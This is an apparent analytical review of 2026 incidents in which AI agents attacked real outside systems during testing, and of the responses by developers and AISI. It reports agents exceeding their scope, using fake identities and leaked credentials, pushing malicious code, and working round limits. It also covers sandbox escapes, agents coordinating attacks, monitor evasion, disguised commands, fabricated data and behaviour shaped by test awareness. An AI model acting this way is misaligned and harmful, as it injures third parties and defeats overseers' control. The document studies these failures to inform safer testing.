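Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praised AISI's technical report as thorough, but asked why, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI was running such a test without better live monitoring. AISI also had its own warning, since it had reported on July 21 that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.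 By July 24, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had published a malicious package in an earlier test, but it is unclear whether anyone there warned AISI.

Before publishing its report, AISI told GitHub about the agents' actions, and GitHub confirmed that some of them had broken its terms of service. Together they removed what the agents had left behind and notified the GitHub users the model had interacted with. AISI's public post does not give the date or wording of those notices, so it does not show how long the maintainer went without knowing who was behind the request.

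### Replaying the attack

On October 23, AISI published a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it mistook the maintainer for a fictional character in the exercise.

A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so from time to time the model writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They corrected misleading wording, such as "personas" for real people, and then added up to 16 clarifications. For instance, they wrote that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that its link to the range was a coincidence, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would affect real people.

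The model then continued for up to 50 turns, with another AI inventing the results of its commands so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, the researchers asked the model whether the attack was in scope and whether it would harm a real person. They ran each of ten models 225 times, with 25 runs at each of nine levels of clarification, ranging from no clarifications to 16. The models continued the attack in 42% of the 2,250 runs, counting runs in which they only prepared it. When a model did not continue, it usually left the earlier actions against the maintainer in place.

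After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in all 25 runs with the full set of clarifications.

A direct order had far more effect. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack the maintainer and to undo what it had done, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but that is still a large drop. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an order would normally come in the prompt rather than in a summary. The summary also still listed the attack among the next steps, but contradictory notes are a reason to stop and check rather than go ahead.

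The gap between answers and actions may exist simply because a model busy with a task often doesn't consider the question. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over well to direct questions but poorly to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this without information about how Anthropic trained the model.

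They also think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, as Anthropic had concluded about its own incidents. They catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In one common argument, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many human programmers keep such files. All the invalid arguments favored the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary carelessness should produce mistakes in both directions. Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on. According to an AI grader, the new evidence in 18 of those 25 runs suggested that the maintainer was real.

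Mythos 5 was the worst case, but three other Anthropic models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also often attacked under conditions in which they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear just for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

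### Attack rates in 100 other scenarios

The researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the July attack was a fluke. Each began with a summary of long, failed attempts to solve the task by permitted means.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
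| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero rate for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the zero rate for Opus 5.5, because a model that mostly stops at practical obstacles may attack once it can overcome them. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since 153 of its 200 runs hit a length limit before finishing. These rates don't measure how often a model would attack in ordinary use, because every scenario started after hours of failure.

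### Models that recognise the test

Anthropic seems from the table to have largely fixed the problem by the time it released Mythos 5.1, but its newer models also suspect much more often that someone is testing their conduct, and that suspicion alone may make a model behave well. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as a test of alignment 45% of the time.

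The drop from 60% to 0.3% could therefore mean that the newer model respects limits everywhere, or that it recognises this kind of test. Both would produce the same figures, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell which is true. Looking only at runs in which the model wrote nothing about being tested would not resolve this, because a model may notice a test without writing that down.

A test result can also look worse than it should if the model thinks its surroundings are fake, because it may attack a website that it would leave alone if it believed the site was real. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in less than 10%. Astra's 32% may therefore be too high, and the researchers left Astra out of their main analysis of the July attack for the same reason.

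Still, Astra's targets were outside the scope it had been given, and models also judge real surroundings to be simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, which was real work. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says nothing is real. This advice is sound, since Mythos 5 had called a real person simulated in July, though exactly how often models make this mistake remains uncertain.

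### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic published its own analysis of the same nine runs on the same day, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Unlike the models in Anthropic's own four incidents, the agent in AISI's test tried to hide what it had done.

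The agent had written that GitHub was probably real, and in the replays its behaviour barely depended on whether it described the maintainer as real. "Dishonesty" therefore seems a fair word, though it might be too strong if the agent had believed that everyone in the discussion was fictional.

Anthropic also replayed the run. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The other models behaved worse in AISI's replays, probably because those began with an attack already under way. Models seem more likely to continue a bad plan than to start one, which matters when one agent takes over another's work.

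Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they differ over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise when they are being evaluated. Anthropic apparently gives more weight to training, while AISI leaves the question open. Anthropic has evidence that training helps, since extra exercises on respecting boundaries made a copy of Mythos 5 reason less selectively. But this doesn't show how much of the drop in AISI's test came from training, so AISI's caution is better supported.

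The two teams' agreement is also weaker confirmation than agreement between independent teams would be, because they discussed their findings throughout and AISI used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the results.

### When the tester runs the model

Anthropic had notified the victims of its own four intrusions, but in July only AISI could see the suspicious traffic, so AISI had to stop the test and tell those affected. When AISI disclosed the incident, Anthropic said it looked forward to working with the institute to learn more, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Whoever is running a model will usually learn of an attack first, so it makes sense for them to warn the victims without waiting for the developer.

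Neither side could fully explain the attack alone, since AISI had the transcripts and Anthropic had the training records. They agreed that a few researchers from each could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. An outside review is especially useful because AISI, which normally tests other organisations' models, was investigating its own mistake. AISI had also scanned about 40,000 of its older transcripts for similar behaviour, iTnews reported in August.

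AISI's incident report does not mention compensation. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but Demir, the maintainer and GitHub all spent time on a problem they had not caused. If the malware had spread, it would have been difficult to decide how much AISI and Anthropic should each pay. AISI chose the open connection, wrote the prompt and had no live monitoring, while Anthropic trained the model and let AISI run it without classifiers. In its October post, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, which puts the main responsibility for containment on the tester. A developer that knows its model has recently attacked outsiders should still have to warn everyone testing it. Testers and developers could agree on these duties, and on who pays for any damage, before a test begins.

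## Disclosures by Meta and Google, and smaller unauthorised actions, August to October 2026

The testing company Irregular, whose misconfigured tests led to the four intrusions by Anthropic's models, also ran tests in which models from Meta and Google entered outside companies' systems. Anthropic published its first cases within a week of finding them, while Meta and Google confirmed theirs only after journalists reported them.

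### Meta's brief statement

The Information made the Meta case public in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. The outlet's unnamed sources identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had changed the victim's internal systems, according to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. On August 5, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, Reuters reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

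Meta blamed a misconfiguration at Irregular that gave the model internet access. The model then "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* (Paganini, 2026). Meta also said the model had neither escaped from a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack. This is consistent with the rest of its account, because a model that already has internet access doesn't need to escape to get online, and many vulnerabilities are easy to exploit. But the extent of the damage is unclear from Meta's account, since a change to internal systems could mean a new user account or a deleted database.

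Little information about this case is public. Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. The victim has not been named, and it is unclear who first noticed the intrusion. Irregular says it told all affected developers about the problem in late July, so Meta may have learned of its case from Irregular. Because Anthropic had alerted Irregular on July 27, Anthropic's search of its own records may also have led to the discovery of the Meta and Google cases.

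A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much like the models in earlier cases at other companies. This comparison is not very informative because the models in those cases behaved differently from one another. One of Anthropic's models stopped when it recognised a real company, while another published malware. Meta promised "a full retrospective" after its investigation. Several mid-September press accounts of the Google case mention Meta's incident but no retrospective, which is weak evidence that Meta had not yet published one.

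### Google's three intrusions

On September 18, Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Press accounts do not specify the version of Gemini. The cybersecurity firm Irregular had given the model a capture-the-flag task about a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and had unintentionally left the model connected to the internet. Gemini guessed a password and entered the real company's service, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. While searching the web for the name, it also found other companies' credentials in public repositories and used them to enter two more systems.

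Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company after the same kind of coincidence, and found accounts there that other AI models had probably left behind. It may have been the same company, but neither Google nor Anthropic has named its victims.

Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini had believed that all three websites were part of the test. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* quotes her as saying Google made sure the three companies knew. Google says it also notified the authorities. According to the company, Gemini stopped on its own each time and did no harm. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini apparently retrieved no information.

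Google concluded that the model was not misaligned. It also saw no need to announce the incidents, because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). This reasoning is weak. Whatever the checks were, they did not prevent Gemini from guessing a password or using other companies' credentials, and it stopped only after gaining access. Anthropic had also been reassured by a model that stopped, but replays later showed that it rarely stopped promptly. Without transcripts or replays, outsiders cannot tell whether Gemini would stop reliably.

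Public information about the Google case comes from the Journal's report and short statements by Google and Irregular, not from a post-mortem. If Google learned of the intrusions when Irregular contacted the affected developers, it kept them from the public for about seven weeks.

### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's search for intrusions had left open how many milder cases there were. On October 9 the company described some of them in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some involved websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* and Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* give the details of most of the cases:

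| Model | Task | What the model did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | Run calculations with a university's public analysis tool | Met an error, found a flaw in the university's server and ran commands on it to finish the work |
| An unreleased research model | Fill in a practice copy of a government form | Submitted the real form, several times, when the copy failed to load or the model had closed it |
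| Haiku 4.5 | Fill in a form but stop before the final step | Submitted it several times, expecting another confirmation page |
| Mythos 5 | Work out where someone had taken a photograph | Used access tokens from a local government's online map to query the map's server directly |
| Mythos 5, working for an Anthropic researcher | Gather data for a statistics task | Used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to get data without paying the fee |
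| Several, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5 | Read web pages with a tool that limits the length of addresses | Used free link-shortening services to get around the limit |

Anthropic presented these cases as examples rather than a complete list, and one case could involve many actions. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, and that the department did not consider them. This may be one of the two form cases in the table, but Anthropic did not name the agencies involved in those cases.

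Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence": when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The exception is Haiku 4.5's form, where the model misjudged what the last button would do. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) compares persistence to reward hacking and reports that Anthropic is revising its training environments so that they don't reward such workarounds.

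Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than its four intrusions. That seems right for most of them, but the university case was also an intrusion, because Mythos Preview ran commands on a server without the owner's permission. The use of link shorteners harmed nobody outside Anthropic, but it matters because the models were getting around a length limit that Anthropic had set to block attacks.

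The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which oversees AI development and safety, used harsher words, describing "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Engadget went further with the headline *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. The government cases in the table are milder than this headline suggests, because the models submitted forms and used tokens that the sites gave to any visitor.

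OpenAI also confirmed in September that its agents had meddled with websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, Engadget reports. According to The Insider, the research lab Transluce recorded a crude, failed attack on the Education Department's website, presumably by OpenAI agents.

### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

On July 18 at 11:27 p.m., Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information from the public.

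Anthropic had instructed Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the tip, in which the model said "I recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The model also asked the police to get in touch, but left the name and contact fields empty.

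Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change its view. The empty contact fields are consistent with this view. However, a detective could not have known this, because the tip looked as though it came from a witness.

The tip went to spam and never reached investigators, and officials did not explain why. The police say that a person reviews every tip before it goes further, according to FOX 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website*. They found no sign that anyone had entered their systems. The police department's filter and procedures kept the harm very small, as nothing on Anthropic's side stopped the tip.

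Anthropic found the submission on September 28, shut down the automated test and added a check for future ones. It told the police on October 7 and met them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them. The police announced the tip on October 9, shortly before Anthropic published its report.

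The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The full delay was 81 days. Anthropic did not know what its model had done for the first 72 days, and it took another nine to tell the police. That is a long time to wait before telling a police department that its files contain invented evidence, but the slow detection was the larger failure. Anthropic had started searching its cyber evaluations five days after the tip, but this run was not a cyber evaluation.

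The police department said its own safeguards had limited the effects, but that this did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as someone with knowledge of a murder. It is reviewing the case with the city's lawyers, the technology office and the mayor's staff. The city plans to look into further regulation.

### Where to set the threshold for disclosure

In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to an Axios report summarised in Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026). These include failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour, and most have caused no known harm. If developers published a separate report on each, readers would struggle to find the more serious cases, such as Mythos 5's malicious package.

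Harmless cases can be the best warning of serious ones. The notes that OpenAI's agents left one another in May hurt nobody, but two months later agents were using such notes to plan the attack on Hugging Face. Another example is one of six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September. On May 15, an internal model that needed revenue data tried access keys that strangers had left exposed on GitHub. One key worked but did not give it the data, so the model made up the figures and attributed them to the website it was supposed to use. OpenAI discovered this ten days later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*. Less than seven weeks after that, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face with the help of leaked credentials.

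Rates can show such a pattern without thousands of reports. OpenAI found instructions to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour in 2.15% of the progress summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra, which makes the problem about eight times rarer in the newer model. The six incident reports can't support that kind of comparison, and OpenAI warns against using them to judge how common the behaviour is.

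Separate thresholds for telling the victim and telling the public would remove much of the difficulty. A developer should tell an organisation whenever a model has done something on the organisation's systems without permission, however minor, because the developer can't judge the harm alone. The police in Philadelphia, unlike Anthropic, could check where the tip had gone. A public report on an individual case makes sense when a model got past an access control, deceived someone or carried on after recognising that it was out of bounds, even if nothing was damaged. For all other cases, the developer could publish only counts by type, as long as it also says how many runs it searched.

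By this standard, Google should have disclosed its three intrusions in the summer, and Anthropic could have given the link shorteners only a line in a table. Publishing can expose weaknesses in the organisations' systems, which is partly why Anthropic left out names and details. It had to judge for itself how much to leave out. In a letter about the Meta incident, Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure obligations, which would give the companies less discretion.

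OpenAI's new reporting framework is meant to get incidents published even before the company has established the cause or a remedy. Early reports will contain mistakes, as OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face did. But that statement prompted Anthropic's search, so if OpenAI had waited until its account was complete, Anthropic's victims would have remained uninformed for longer.

### What a developer's silence shows

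ETV Bharat and TelecomTalk name OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as the developers affected by Irregular's tests. Neither mentions xAI, Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. Both articles concern a single tester's mistake, so they don't show whether those other companies have had incidents or published reviews of their own.

A developer's lack of reported incidents is good evidence of a clean record only if the developer has searched its transcripts and would have published what it found. Anthropic was silent about an intrusion from January until July 2026 because it had not searched its transcripts. Google stayed silent about cases it apparently knew of because it did not think they needed announcing. Mint, citing Reuters, reports that an AI expert suspects leading companies have had other undetected or undisclosed incidents.

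There are innocent explanations too. A company that rarely runs long tests with internet access gives its models fewer chances to do harm. If a developer releases open-weight models, as many Chinese labs do, even a thorough search could cover only its own use of them.

A developer that wants credit for a clean record could publish how many transcripts it searched, how many came from runs with a working internet connection, and what it counted as an incident. Anthropic's first search missed an intrusion, but outsiders could see where the search was weak because the company gave the number of runs and described its method.

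## What developers and affected companies changed, and the evidence that it works

After the intrusions of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic changed how they isolate tests, monitor for problems, train their models and decide when to stop a run. Most of the evidence that these changes work comes from the two companies themselves. Google concluded that its safety checks had worked, and Meta promised a retrospective, so there is little to assess at either company.

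### Closing the ways out

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection in July, but they reached the internet through Artifactory, a shared service that was connected to it. On July 20 OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and cut all outbound network access from the research environment involved. It also required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates a program from the real machine. It later removed Artifactory from that environment.

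In its technical report, OpenAI describes a longer-term design that assumes agents will sometimes take over a machine or a service. High-risk workloads are not allowed any route to the internet, direct or through another service. If they need web pages, they get stored copies from a controlled service. One set of network controls protects the sandbox, and an independent set protects the surrounding cluster. Further controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own boundaries, which agents did on July 19 when they opened connections to the public internet.

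This design addresses the right weakness, since agents escaped in July by exploiting a single shared service. It is less clear how much of the design is in place, because on August 26 OpenAI still described many of the restrictions as under way. OpenAI also gave no results from attempts to break out of the new environment. Future models will also be harder to contain. OpenAI reported that its later model Astra escaped a browser's sandbox during an expert-led assessment and ran commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company encrypts saved copies of Astra and paused any internal work with it that did not meet its new safeguards.

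A misconfiguration had left the connection open, so Anthropic's models had not needed to break out. The company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and had unreleased models look for ways out that staff could then close. Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach something off limits. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

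These measures focused on cyber tests, but the false murder tip in Philadelphia came from a routine exercise with web pages. In its October report on such cases, Anthropic said it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is probably the most reliable way to prevent such accidents, but while the suspension lasts, Anthropic cannot use its internal evaluations to test how its agents behave on live websites, where customers will use them.

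### Rules for outside testers

All four of Anthropic's own intrusions happened in tests that an outside company had built. Anthropic now asks all organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to blocking internet access by default, trying to break their own sandboxes before using them, and confirming that every task has a solution. To check a sandbox, testers should first examine its configuration and then have the model attempt to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

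Prompts should state which targets and actions are in scope and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone misconfigures the network, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and it gave Claude a reason to think the real internet was a simulation.

The rule about prompts has better experimental support than most of the other measures. In Anthropic's replays, a note prohibiting access stopped Opus 4.7 from engaging with the real company's site at all. Instructions worked less reliably on Mythos 5, which sometimes attacked even when AISI's researchers had told it not to, so isolation is still necessary even though clear limits reduce the danger considerably.

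OpenAI said in August that it would give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk work. That is weaker than the commitment Anthropic asks for, although Anthropic also leaves much of the checking to the testers. Anthropic says that if a test needs internet access, it will work out with the tester whether they can reliably stop a model that goes beyond its scope. AISI's July test probably would not have met this requirement, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents live.

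### Faster alerts and a duty to pause

In July, no monitor was reading the reasoning of the agents that planned the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models of Astra's class, the requirement covers all tool use.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole run. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

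OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system flags worrying activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

A rule like this could have made a large difference on July 19. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, so staff would have had until 12:33 to rule out a real problem or pause the test. The agents were reading OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping the test only at 17:37. The rule also requires responders to rule out a real problem if they want to keep a test running. On June 27 they let a test continue even though they had confirmed that agents were using a shared service to move through the network.

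But an hour can be too long. On July 11 an agent obtained production credentials from Hugging Face three minutes after uploading its malicious dataset. OpenAI is working on ways to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers a page. In its internal cyber evaluations, Anthropic already uses a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also adapted the classifier for use in training, with changes meant to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

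### What the monitors would have caught

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the "initial relevant activity" and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It does not say which activity would have triggered the page. If the page had come when agents first got online, the team would have had about 76 hours to act before the agents uploaded the first malicious dataset. But if it had come only a little more than a day before the breach, agents would already have taken over a Modal customer's container and used someone else's account at Organization 1.

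OpenAI also had a second model review past runs, using the auto-review mode of its coding product Codex. This mode checks actions that need elevated permissions before Codex takes them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The company did not publish the number of runs or the false alarm rate.

Anthropic gave more detail, including failures. It applied three safeguards to the records of its first three intrusions:

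| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifiers that block cyber misuse of Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
| Auto mode in Claude Code, which blocks risky actions | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% of actions | Would have blocked 7% of actions |
| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the run, probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

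Anthropic says its new blocking monitors catch these behaviours reliably, but it gives no figures. The auto mode results are more informative because Anthropic had not built auto mode for this kind of incident. Auto mode would probably have stopped two of the attacks but not the third, in which the internal model's run looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode's instructions allow.

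### Why tests on a known incident look too good

When a company tests a safeguard on a past incident, its staff already know what the safeguard should find. OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitor's ability to recognise the behaviour seen in July, but does not make clear whether the version it now uses includes those improvements. If it does, the monitor's success on the July runs is weak evidence that it would catch new kinds of behaviour. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitor's builders knew nothing about.

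A test that contains only attacks also cannot measure false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would pass. Anthropic's cyber classifiers came close to doing that, because they reacted within the first 7,000 tokens of each run, probably to the description of a hacking exercise. They would have prevented the intrusions by stopping the test itself, which is why Anthropic does not use them in cyber evaluations. OpenAI's statement that its product safeguards would have flagged ExploitGym as unsafe has the same weakness.

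An old transcript also can't show what an agent would have done after a block. When Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run from points where auto mode would have blocked an action, the model often tried to do something similar in another way. Its attempts were fairly simple, and Anthropic thinks auto mode would usually have stopped them. OpenAI's agents were more successful in July, when they got around the repaired Artifactory in less than two days.

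Astra, the next model, may also be harder to monitor. In July the agents wrote openly about cheating and attacking, so their reasoning was easy to flag. Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than Sol can, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Detectors that inspect the model's internal activity may help, since they do not depend only on what it writes, but OpenAI has not yet published how well they work.

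Records of actions can mislead as well. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands. Both could be true if the logs correctly recorded the command an agent appeared to run while a different one ran instead. In that case, a monitor would need evidence from the machine itself as well as the transcript. The sensors OpenAI plans to add to its machines could provide that evidence.

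### Changing how the models behave

OpenAI is expanding its use of training graders that assess how a model carries out a task as well as whether it succeeds. These graders reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI is also building exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stay within their permissions during long tasks. The exercises address what happened on the message board, where one agent dropped its objections to attacking Hugging Face after another agent wrote "GO".

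OpenAI has also introduced thresholds for responding to misbehaviour during training. Depending on the severity, staff must contain the problem immediately, correct it during the run or correct it before the next run. The company has not published the thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how bad a model's behaviour must be before OpenAI stops training it.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training for Mythos Preview because the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented more severe incidents and that gaps in it contributed to the ones that happened. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, and the company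 is now making such warnings harder to dismiss.

OpenAI's most striking result is that attacks fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with a customer product's harness and system prompt. This preliminary result concerns instructions rather than training. OpenAI attributes it to Codex in one place in its report and to ChatGPT in another. OpenAI did not publish the original rate or the number of runs, and it did not separate the effect of the harness from that of the prompt.

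A hundredfold reduction may still leave many attacks in a large test. A model that originally attacked in half of its runs would still attack in one of every 200, or about 100 times among 20,000 agents. When agents can share what they find, one successful attack may be enough. The result is more reassuring for customers, who use the products with these instructions, than for capability tests. But OpenAI now sets prompt requirements when it restarts research workloads, so some of the benefit may carry over.

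OpenAI's newer model, Astra, did extremely well on tests resembling the incident. It scored 0.0% on a test that, according to the newsletter Transformer, essentially replicated the conditions that led to the attack. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The improvement was much smaller in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

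This difference could mean that Astra learned to avoid July's mistakes in particular, or that the coding tasks reveal other kinds of misbehaviour that are harder to remove. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders more often than Sol did, though it usually recognised the results of its commands as fake. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

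Anthropic's results also vary with the test. In simulated coding tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. But in Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag tasks, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in a third of runs. A developer that had used only the coding tasks would have thought the problem was solved. Anthropic has since added both kinds of task to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model, and it admits that it did not foresee the summer's incidents in its earlier tests.

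### Who may stop a run

OpenAI staff who receive its most severe alerts are now allowed to end the experiment themselves, at any hour. The company is also building a tool that can stop all evaluations of a given task or type of agent at once. It promised to specify who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems, tell affected parties and restart work, but it has not publicly identified those people or teams.

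OpenAI's leaders have shown that they will accept some delay. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on August 26. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. But these pauses followed a public crisis and had the leaders' support. An engineer who receives an ambiguous alert at night faces a harder decision, and no published exercise shows whether the new rules would lead that engineer to stop an expensive run.

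### What outside defenders changed

Hugging Face closed the entry point, replaced credentials and set up faster alerts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) recommends much of this response to other companies, particularly replacing credentials on a large scale and using AI to reconstruct events. It also advises them to treat every AI agent as an insider with privileged but limited access, and includes a checklist for the coming week, month and quarter. The industry group published this advice on July 27, before OpenAI revealed that its agents had worked together through a message board, so companies should also use the later findings.

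The group argues that basic security measures alone cannot stop autonomous agents. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security firm Sophos, McKerchar argues that long-established fundamentals still decide the outcome. The Hugging Face case supports part of each view. Ordinary precautions would not have revealed the unknown flaws the agents used to get in, but giving a shared account fewer rights would have limited how far they got.

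JFrog issued fixes for Artifactory, and OpenAI helped JFrog reproduce the flaws and check that the fixes worked. The fixes mainly protect other users, since OpenAI has removed Artifactory from the environment that the agents escaped.

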